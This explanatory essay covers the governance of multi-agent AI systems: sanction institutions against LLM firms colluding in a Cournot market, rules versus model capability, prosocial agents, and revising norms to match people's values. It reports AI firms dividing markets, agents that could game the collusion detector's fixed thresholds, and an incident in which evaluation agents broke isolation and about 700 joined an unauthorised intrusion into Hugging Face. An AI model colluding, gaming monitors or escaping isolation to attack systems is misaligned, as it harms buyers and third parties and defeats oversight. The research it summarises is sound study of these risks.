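The rules in the institutional condition are set out in a governance graph, a public list of the standings a firm can have (active, under warning, fined, suspended or credited) and the permitted moves between them. A program called the Oracle looks for signs of collusion in the market data, using fixed thresholds instead of a language model. Another program, the Controller, changes a firm's standing only by moves listed in the graph and records each change in a log that nobody can rewrite.

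Suppose Firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B for several rounds, while Firm 2 does the reverse. Each product now has only one seller, so the Oracle opens a case. The rule requires every firm to choose its quantities independently, and the listed response to a first violation is to move the firm from active to warning status, which carries no penalty. In the next round, Firm 1 reads that it is under review, that penalties will follow if the problem continues, and that it should diversify its production. It also sees Firm 2's status.

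If Firm 1 carries on, the Controller fines it 35% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. On a profit of $1,800, the fine is $630. That leaves $1,170, which is less than the $1,444 Firm 1 could earn by competing. Further violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%. As a last resort, the Controller can suspend the firm, setting its output to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

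To recover, Firm 1 has to make both products again. After two clean rounds in a row, it earns a credit, which it can use to reduce its penalty. It then stays briefly in the credited state ("rehabilitated" in the notices) before returning to the active state. Another violation during this time puts it back under review.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, sanctions should deter even a firm that cares only about profit if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If each round is treated separately, dividing the market earns Firm 1 an extra $356, so a fine of $630 deters it if p is at least 0.56. At the 75% rate, the fine is $1,350 and a p of 0.26 is enough.

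Firm 1 may not be able to recover by itself. Recovery requires a concentration of 0.65 or less. If Firm 1 starts making both products but Firm 2 still makes only B, A still has a single seller and a concentration of 1. If the requirement applies to each product, Firm 1 would have to wait for Firm 2 to change.

The rule also leaves out the party to whom the firm owes its obligation, which Singh includes in a norm. It specifies only who must do what and under which condition, so buyers can't demand an explanation for a high price, and a firm with an innocent reason for specialising has nobody to explain it to.

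### Results of the market experiment

| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

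The institution reduced the average tier for all six combinations of models. The researchers' most conservative test gives p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with only six combinations.

The constitution made little difference on average, but its effect varied by model. It lowered the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a designer who tested the constitution only on Grok-4 Fast would have concluded that it worked.

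The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so it didn't make the firms obedient from the start. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. No run in any condition reached tier 0.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions don't reliably constrain agents under pressure to maximise profit, while enforceable consequences can change what they do. The result fits that conclusion, but the two conditions differed in more than enforcement. Firms under the institution received a notice every round with their current standing and how to improve it. Firms under the constitution got no notice when they broke the rules, and its text included an instruction to maximise their own profit. Sending the same notices without the fines would have shown how much the fines added.

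The researchers also tested several versions of the institution in this kind of market before choosing one. They then fixed its settings and collected new runs, which is good practice. But they report no similar search for a better-worded constitution, so the experiment compares a tuned institution with a single untuned constitution.

A more serious problem is that the tiers measure how firms divide a market, not what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues often saw firms settle on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That counts as severe collusion because the firms specialise so heavily, but the price is $57.50, lower than under competition. Firms' profits were lower under the institution, but fines also reduced them, so they don't show whether buyers were better off. The Oracle checks for the same patterns that determine the tier, and the notices tell firms to avoid them. Firms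 could learn to diversify just enough to pass the Oracle's checks while keeping prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds can encourage this kind of gaming.

### Better rules or a more capable model

A designer whose agents perform badly could also replace them with more capable ones. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tries to separate the effects of better rules and better models by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Han also runs a comparison that keeps a rule's procedure but breaks the information it depends on. For example, if sending each question to the agent with the right credentials raises accuracy by 50 points, and doing the same with scrambled credentials raises it by 45, then the credentials account for only 5 of the 50 points.

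Han uses "institution" broadly, to cover any rule about who sees, reports or checks information. In one task, a group has to find the right answer among 12 using 16 clue cards, each of which rules something out. No agent sees all the cards. Under the rule, agents copy out their cards, each copy is checked against the original, and the results are collected in a shared table. The group was right 26% of the time when the agents' cards covered an average of 36% of the decisive clues, and always right when they covered all of them. With the same number of model calls, a group using a small model under this rule scored 58 percentage points higher than a group using a model almost nine times as large without the rule.

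Rules also helped when the information was bad. In one task, some reports were faulty, and checking them against the evidence raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. In another, several reports repeated the same mistake, and the small model with a checking rule beat the large model without one by 68 points because the large model treated repetition as confirmation. Han designed these tasks so that missing or faulty information was the main obstacle. The results show that a more capable model can't make up for such problems, but not how often real groups have them.

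More capable models sometimes made the rules unnecessary. In three other tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with a working rule than with a broken one, because it could do the same work from the raw records. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do some of that work, and DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited greatly from the rules. Han ran only ten matched trials per task in this comparison, but the results suggest that designers should retest their rules when they change models, because a useful rule can become an unnecessary burden.

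In the test closest to the Cournot experiment, simulated agents could misreport what they knew for private gain. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, more than giving the agents better information did. But when the audits couldn't identify false reports, even the heaviest sanction had no effect.

Han then replaced the reporters with language models. The Llama and Mistral models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the sanctions had nothing to deter. The finding about audits therefore comes from agents that Han programmed to respond to incentives. The language models in the market experiment did collude, but that experiment didn't vary how well the institution could detect collusion.

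### Whether rules can be enough

These experiments bear on a dispute about where researchers should put their effort. Pierucci and colleagues want to design institutions that work whatever the agents are like. They would make compliance the best choice even for an agent with bad goals, because a model may acquire goals that its developers didn't intend and behave well only during testing. They see this as an addition to training models well, not a replacement for it.

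*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this approach. The researchers tested six language models in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Without any special arrangement, every model acted selfishly. The researchers then let the models play repeatedly, see each other's past behaviour, hand their decisions to a mediator, or agree to contracts.

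In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even if they care only about their own points.

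Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repeated play was much less effective when partners changed. Cooperation also increased when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the most profitable strategies, which suggests that competition would strengthen these arrangements. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% once agents could track reputations and cut ties with defectors.

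Tewolde and colleagues doubt that instructing or training models to be considerate will work reliably, because developers and users must choose to do it, and a user may prefer an agent that wins. They also cite findings that training models to reason better can make them less cooperative.

The opposing view is that rules leave gaps that can be filled only by prosocial agents, which care about others' welfare as well as their own. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that rules for selfish people have limits. When a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, no rule for the sale can be efficient while also needing no outside money and leaving neither person worse off. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) recommends using such results to decide which aim to give up.

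*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) relies on a different limit, that no contract can cover every situation. Suppose two firms' agents write software together. One agent loses 2 points by testing carefully. Its testing saves the other firm 6 points in risky weeks, which are half of all weeks, and nothing in ordinary weeks. The contract can require testing but can't distinguish risky weeks from ordinary ones.

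| | Risky week | Ordinary week | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract never requires testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract always requires testing | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Agent tests only in risky weeks | +4 | 0 | +2 |

A selfish agent will test only if the contract makes it, so the firms can average at most 1 point. Huang and colleagues model a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff. In a risky week, testing changes this sum by −2 + 4λ, so the agent tests if λ is more than 0.5. In an ordinary week, testing changes it by −2 − 2λ, so the agent never tests. An agent with λ above 0.5 that can recognise a risky week therefore achieves the full 2 points without any rule.

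Huang and colleagues prove that such a gap exists under every contract available to the designer. Their proof assumes that, under each of these contracts, selfish agents would not settle on the best joint outcome in some situations. The gap follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the important question is how often the assumption is true. In the software example, it is false if the firms can verify which failures resulted from a lack of testing. A payment of 3 points for each such failure would then lead even a selfish agent to test only in risky weeks. Huang and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply where contracts can cover everything, but they consider such settings unrealistic.

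*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* also tests language models in social dilemmas and in simulations where agents share a limited resource. The prosocial agents were models given an added instruction to maximise the group's welfare. In the simulations, they gained more in total, preserved the resource more often and overused it less, whatever kind of contract they had. These results are evidence that models can follow such an instruction, but weaker evidence that a developer can build an agent that stays considerate when its user wants it to win.

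This seems to conflict with the Cournot experiment, where a written instruction had little effect. The results may differ because the constitution prohibited collusion but left profit as each firm's goal, whereas Huang and colleagues changed the goal. Nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction in the same market.

### Prosocial towards whom

The Cournot market also shows a difficulty with prosocial agents, because making them more considerate of each other would produce the collusion that the institution exists to prevent. Buyers are not players in the game, so the total in Huang and colleagues' formula would include only the two firms' profits. An agent that cared about its rival's profit would prefer dividing the market, which earns each firm $1,800, to competing, which earns each $1,444. Buyers would then pay $70 instead of $63.33. The formula would have to include buyers, which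 again requires identifying the stakeholders.

Prosocial agents may also need institutions to protect them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones that have no way to verify that a partner is cooperative. Someone would have to run that check and act against agents that fake the result.

It is unclear how many prosocial agents are needed. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a single aligned agent could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone, in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If this happens more widely, some of the benefit could arrive before every developer adopts prosocial training. But agents open to this kind of persuasion might also be persuaded to behave harmfully.

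*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to work on the agents themselves. Developers usually train an agent as if the world around it were fixed, but releasing the agent changes how everyone else behaves, so its training no longer matches the world it acts in. The same problem applies to rules, since firms will adapt to any threshold the Oracle uses.

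The evidence supports using sanctions where someone can detect a violation and knows what outcome to aim for. Gimli's system could detect and penalise a public post that tags Harold's location, but it would have more trouble with a caption that only a friend of Harold's would recognise as a clue. No list of forbidden captions would be complete, so Harold's privacy would depend partly on whether Gimli gives any weight to his interests.

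### From small tasks to open settings

The market experiment made enforcement unusually easy. It had two firms, the Oracle saw everything they produced, and the Controller could take their profits. Neither firm could leave the market, return under another name or talk privately with its rival. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to test markets with three or more firms and with direct communication. Han's tasks also have known right answers, so researchers can tell whether a check worked.

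In an open setting, an operator can copy or replace an agent. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that this weakens reputations and makes sanctions harder to enforce, because the operator of a fined agent can switch to a new one. Like Singh, Törnberg would hold an identifiable person or organisation accountable. Frank would then still owe a fine if he replaced Gimli, but the fine would deter Gimli only if Gimli took Frank's losses into account.

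Agents can also develop practices that nobody designed. Törnberg's example is an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents cooperated very effectively, so cooperation is not a reliable sign of alignment. A rule requiring isolation can also fail when agents act together, as in this incident, which tests of one agent at a time would miss.

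Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents the same tasks under different rules and measuring what they achieve and whether they keep to the purposes people set. Researchers can rarely do this with human societies, which differ in many ways besides their rules. The results would still depend on the models, as the constitution's opposite effects on Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini suggest.

Such tests should record attempted violations as well as successful ones. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, found that violations can be equally rare because agents don't attempt them or because enforcement stops them. If Gimli never reveals Harold's location, its designer should find out whether it ever tried to, because an agent that was merely blocked may behave differently under weaker enforcement.

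## Revising norms and values after the system is running

At nineteen, Frank promised to tell Grace where he was whenever he left home. If nobody revises that norm, Gimli will still be sending her Frank's location when Frank is thirty-five and has children of his own. Gimli will be working and Frank will be keeping his promise, but the norm will no longer have a purpose.

A system can also stop fitting its members' values because its membership changes. In the example of group photographs, Harold and four students had an average privacy weight of 0.34. Suppose two students with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 graduate, and two people with weights of 0.8 join. The average rises to 0.60, although nobody's own weight has changed. The newcomers also had no say in setting the norms.

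The people who stay may change how they rank their values, as Frank might if a stranger followed him home. New technology can also weaken a norm that everyone still supports. A ban on tagging Harold's location protects him less once software can recognise Times Square in the background of a photograph. Testing before launch can't settle these matters, because it relies on what designers know about people and technology at the time. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, warn that norms left unchanged for too long can become partly or wholly irrelevant. After reviewing 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents.

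### Value-norm equilibrium

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri and colleagues say a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values are aligned. Each person and their agent can then satisfy both norms and values. At the mathematics competition, for example, Frank can keep his promise to Grace and still get the recognition he wants. At the rehabilitation centre, he can't keep the promise without giving up privacy, so the norm and his values are misaligned.

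A value-norm equilibrium differs from the equilibrium that economists look for in a market. If a fine is so high that nobody gains by breaking a hated norm, the situation may be stable in the game-theoretic sense, but it is still a value-norm disequilibrium because people are obeying a norm that conflicts with their values.

Misalignment can arise because members have very different value preferences, because they don't discover a preference until they have to act on it, or because the norms ignore some members' preferences. Ajmeri and colleagues illustrate the types of misalignment with examples from a pandemic.

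| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone whose values oppose it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
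| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement remains after the pandemic ends |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

One conflict can take several of these forms. A woman whose religion opposes vaccination is in conflict with the norm as soon as vaccination becomes mandatory. She must then either comply and act against her values or refuse and violate the norm. An official who counts only violations will miss her if she complies. The lung patient is even easier to miss, because her colleagues may not be breaking any norm.

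### Revising norms and reconsidering values

The organisation that governs a system can respond to misalignment by revising its norms, as it should when a vaccination requirement is still in force after the pandemic has ended. Members can respond through value reflection, in which they reconsider the order of their values or how strongly they prefer one to another, or recognise a preference they had never put into words. For example, a passenger who has never considered why a stranger might need him to wear a mask could change his mind about wearing one without any change to the rule.

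The agenda grew out of a 2025 seminar. The seminar's report, *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, includes the working group's observation that researchers have studied changes in norms more than changes in values. In a talk summarised in the report, Timotheus Kampik of the software company SAP said that businesses already use software to check compliance, but people still have to handle exceptions, deliberate violations and changes in norms.

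### From ignored masks to a new norm

Suppose a rail company requires masks on all its trains. Over a month, staff record 1,000 passenger journeys, 660 of them without a mask. Most passengers go without masks in every week of the month, not just on a few days that a heatwave might explain, so the company looks for the cause.

Of the 660 violations, 540 happened in nearly empty carriages, where only 60 of 600 passengers wore masks. In crowded carriages, 280 of 400 did. Passengers tell staff that they see no point in a mask when nobody is sitting nearby. A patients' association then tells the company that people with lung disease used to choose the emptier carriages but have stopped taking the train, so they don't appear in the violation records.

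Software can do part of this diagnosis. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, used a Bayesian network, which models how some events affect the probability of others. The network learned from data on a running traffic simulation how obeying or breaking each norm related to the system's objectives, and their program revised the sanctions accordingly. Such a program would account for the railway's lung patients only if somebody had made their access to the train an objective.

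The company considers four candidates. The figure for the reserved carriage is based on the assumption that 50 of the unmasked passengers in nearly empty carriages were sitting in the carriage the company would reserve.

| Candidate | Recorded journeys that would break it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the norm and raise the fine | 660, before any deterrence | More masks and more resentment |
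| Masks in crowded carriages only | 120 | More comfort for most passengers, less protection for lung patients |
| Masks in crowded carriages and one reserved carriage | 170 | Almost as much comfort, and somewhere safer for lung patients to sit |
| No norm | 0 | No protection for anyone |

Programs can also generate candidate revisions. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that revises prohibitions with a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. The program can weaken this norm by ending the limit at the fifth kilometre, strengthen it by including trucks, or alter it to prohibit a different set of journeys. It then selects the candidate that correctly classifies the largest share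 of recorded journeys, forbidding the bad ones and allowing the good ones.

They tested this on 100 randomly generated norms, each applied to 1,500 simulated vehicles, a quarter of which ignored it. A journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and kept emissions below a limit. Average accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.56 with weakening, to 0.75 with strengthening and to 0.78 with alteration. In their fuller experiments, accuracy improved by about 30% on the journeys the program had learned from, but by only about 13% on new ones.

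These figures measure how well a revised norm classifies recorded journeys, not how drivers would respond to it. The program also takes the verdict on each journey as given, so members' values matter only if they influence those verdicts. Lung patients could help judge the train journeys, but a single verdict of good or bad cannot record a disagreement between them and other passengers.

An exhaustive search for the best revision may be impractical. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding a norm that classifies all the recorded behaviour perfectly, or revising an existing norm to do so, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore settle for approximate revisions.

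Choosing between the candidates requires deliberation. Morris-Martin and colleagues built a system in which agents can start this process themselves. An agent reports an action it tried, what happened, what it expected and why. Another agent, called a synthesiser, uses a record of up to seven states around that action to search for a revision that would make the action acceptable without changing anything else. The other synthesisers check whether the revision would let the agents they represent perform the action successfully, and then vote. If a majority approves, an agent called the Oracle, unrelated to the one in the market experiment, checks the proposal against a list of revisions it must not accept.

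Morris-Martin and colleagues showed in a small case study that this could work. Their agents always comply with norms, so an agent makes a request when it can't do what it wants, rather than after a violation. The procedure would also serve the lung patients badly. Most synthesisers would approve a rule limited to crowded carriages, because it would let their passengers travel without masks elsewhere. Only the Oracle could stop it, and only if somebody had included the patients' interests in its list.

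Ajmeri and colleagues want deliberation to be fair, transparent and hard to manipulate. The rail company could invite lung patients, other passengers and conductors to compare the candidates, and agree beforehand not to adopt one that keeps any group off the trains. Suppose they choose the reserved carriage. The new norm requires a mask in any carriage that is more than half full, and at all times in the front carriage. The company announces a starting date, updates the agents that advise passengers, and schedules a review after three months. At the review, it checks whether lung patients have returned and how many people broke the rule.

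### Why compliance is a poor measure by itself

If the company had judged the candidates by violations alone, it would have abolished the norm.

People can also comply with a norm without sharing the value behind it. Suppose 95% of passengers wear masks on each of two railways, on the first because they want to protect each other and on the second because they fear the inspectors. If the inspectors went on strike, most passengers on the second railway might stop wearing masks.

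People can also comply for reasons other than conviction or fear of a fine. Dönmez and Falenska draw on Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a social norm depends on what people expect others to do and on the approval or disapproval they anticipate. For example, everyone in a carriage might wear a mask because each passenger wrongly thinks the others would disapprove of someone without one.

People who violate a norm don't always want a different one. The working group in De Vos and colleagues' report considers a person who values the traditional family and lives where the law prohibits abortion. She might have an abortion and also protest against it. Her actions conflict with each other, but she isn't asking for the law to change.

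To find out why people comply, the rail company could survey them anonymously, or suspend inspections on randomly chosen trains and see who still wears a mask. Ajmeri and colleagues would also monitor whether people contest a norm, how fair and burdensome they find it, and how they respond emotionally to enforcement. This would reveal some discontent that doesn't show up in violation records, but it would also give the organisation sensitive information about how to influence its members.

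### Indices, tipping points and timescales

Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research agenda that includes several ways to measure misalignment and predict its effects. They give no formulas for these measures and report no experiments.

One proposed index would measure how far each person's actions satisfy both their values and the norms. Others would combine misalignment across a group or the whole system while taking account of minorities. Suppose misalignment runs from 0 to 1, and 90 passengers score 0.1 while 10 lung patients score 0.9. The average is only 0.18, even though the norms serve the patients badly. Whoever designs the index has to decide how much the patients' scores should count, which raises the same ethical problem as combining value rankings. Another index would track misalignment over time, because people should respond differently to a steady score of 0.18 than to one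 that swings between 0 and 0.36.

Ajmeri and colleagues also expect two kinds of tipping point. In the first, changes in members' values trigger a revision of the norms. This might happen when people lose confidence that an organisation can protect something important, such as their security, and stop following its norms. In the second, a norm becomes so widely accepted that it permanently changes people's values. Knowing how close a system is to either point would help an organisation decide when to revise a norm and when to resist pressure to do so.

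Tipping points may be very hard to locate. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how small differences between people can decide whether a crowd acts. Suppose one of 100 passengers takes off his mask whatever the others do, another takes hers off once one person has, another once two have, and so on. Eventually all 100 take off their masks. If the passenger who was going to follow one person waits for two instead, only the first mask comes off. A survey would probably not detect the difference between these two groups.

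The pace of revision also matters, because the environment, the norms and people's values change at different speeds. An infection may recede in weeks, while the company revises its rules once a year and passengers' attitudes to health take even longer to shift. People stop trusting norms that lag too far behind, but if norms change every week, passengers can't keep up or know what to expect of each other. A company that relies on two-month-old figures might also tighten its rule just as infections fall and relax it as they rise again. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems through feedback, to find a safe rate of change.

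### Values over months and years

Someone's behaviour on one day may be weak evidence of whether their values have changed. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that AI systems should reason about values over the long term. In one of its examples, a person who normally cycles to work drives in severe weather and plans to make up for it by not using the car for a weekend trip. An agent that looked only at the drive might conclude that he now cares less about the environment, even though his behaviour over the whole week fits his values.

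People's values also change, so the values built into a system at launch gradually stop matching the ones they hold. An agent therefore has to tolerate lapses without ignoring real change. Tzeng and Dignum acknowledge that it is unclear when a temporary deviation has become permanent. A designer could choose a period in advance, such as a month. If the cyclist were still driving every day after that, his agent would ask whether his priorities had changed.

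Compromising a value now and making up for it later works less well when someone else is harmed. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values transparency but whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during negotiations. She can be open again later, but by then the client may have signed a bad contract. Similarly, Frank can't make up for exposing Harold's location on Monday by protecting it for the rest of the week. An agent can reasonably average over time when only its user's values are at stake, but it has to comply every time with a norm that protects Harold.

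### Serving people or changing them

Value-norm equilibrium requires norms and values to match, regardless of which changed to produce the match. Suppose a photo-sharing system requires Harold to appear in public pictures. Its operator could drop the requirement, or it could make the private option slow and awkward and show Harold compliments whenever he appears in public, until he no longer minds. Either way, his misalignment falls to zero. Chopra and Singh's definition of an ethical system doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it compares outcomes with the values people hold at the time. The operator could even reach equilibrium by making Harold so uncomfortable that he leaves.

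Systems can change values without anyone planning it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how intelligent systems reinforce some norms through rewards, discourage other behaviour through automated monitoring and introduce new expectations. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) warns that changes in values can become routine without much public debate. For example, institutions that use tireless machines may come to expect constant readiness for a crisis.

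Ajmeri and colleagues' proposals are vulnerable to this objection. They write about "influencing the values of its member actors" and want tools to "predict, detect and exploit" tipping points. They also suggest including misalignment indices in the objectives that agents and organisations optimise. A program rewarded for lowering Harold's index would have an incentive to change his values whenever that was easier than changing the norm.

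One argument for having members reflect on their values is that an organisation that always adapts to its members may end up fitting its norms to passing or idiosyncratic demands. If members never reconsider their values, the organisation can deal with lasting conflicts only by making its norms more rigid or complex. People also sometimes discover what they value only when they have to act. An organisation can't avoid influencing values anyway, because its norms affect what people get used to. After Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004, many smokers came to support the ban. But they knew about the law, could argue against it and could vote for politicians who opposed it.

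In Ajmeri and colleagues' proposal, a member's agent watches for conflicts, consults the member when necessary and leaves a process that others can audit. They want this to happen "without undermining autonomy and pluralism". They also accept that a system can work well when it is only close to equilibrium, and that some disobedience may be desirable. Members could deliberately break a norm in a low-risk way that serves their values and explain why, so that the organisation learns where the norm is wrong. Perfect obedience would remove this source of information, and might also result from successful manipulation.

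These reasons support giving people a chance to reflect, but they don't prevent an organisation from abusing it. Reflection would start when an agent repeatedly failed to find an action that satisfied both the norm and its user's values. A bad norm would cause that failure as easily as a badly considered value, so repeated failure should also start a review of the norm.

*Full-Stack Alignment* draws on theories that judge a new value by whether it is an improvement from the perspective of the person who holds it. By this standard, Harold should be able to explain what he learned that changed his mind. His explanation wouldn't be enough to show that the change was an improvement, because he might sincerely give one even if he had been thoroughly manipulated.

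The safeguards therefore have to cover how the change happened. Harold's agent should tell him which norm conflicts with his values and who would benefit if he changed them. It should offer reasons and evidence without rewarding him for agreeing or making it harder to refuse, and he should be able to keep his old ranking without penalty. The operator shouldn't write the agent's questions or receive Harold's private answers.

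An auditor could also measure misalignment against the values Harold held before the process began. Suppose his privacy weight was 0.9 and the norm suits people with a weight of 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.4. If his weight falls to 0.5, the gap disappears by his current values but remains 0.4 by his earlier ones. This doesn't prove manipulation, since Harold may have good reasons for his new view, but the auditor should ask what they are. The auditor should also compare results across members. If almost everyone who reflects moves towards the existing norms, and their objections almost never lead to a revision, the operator is probably using reflection to secure agreement.
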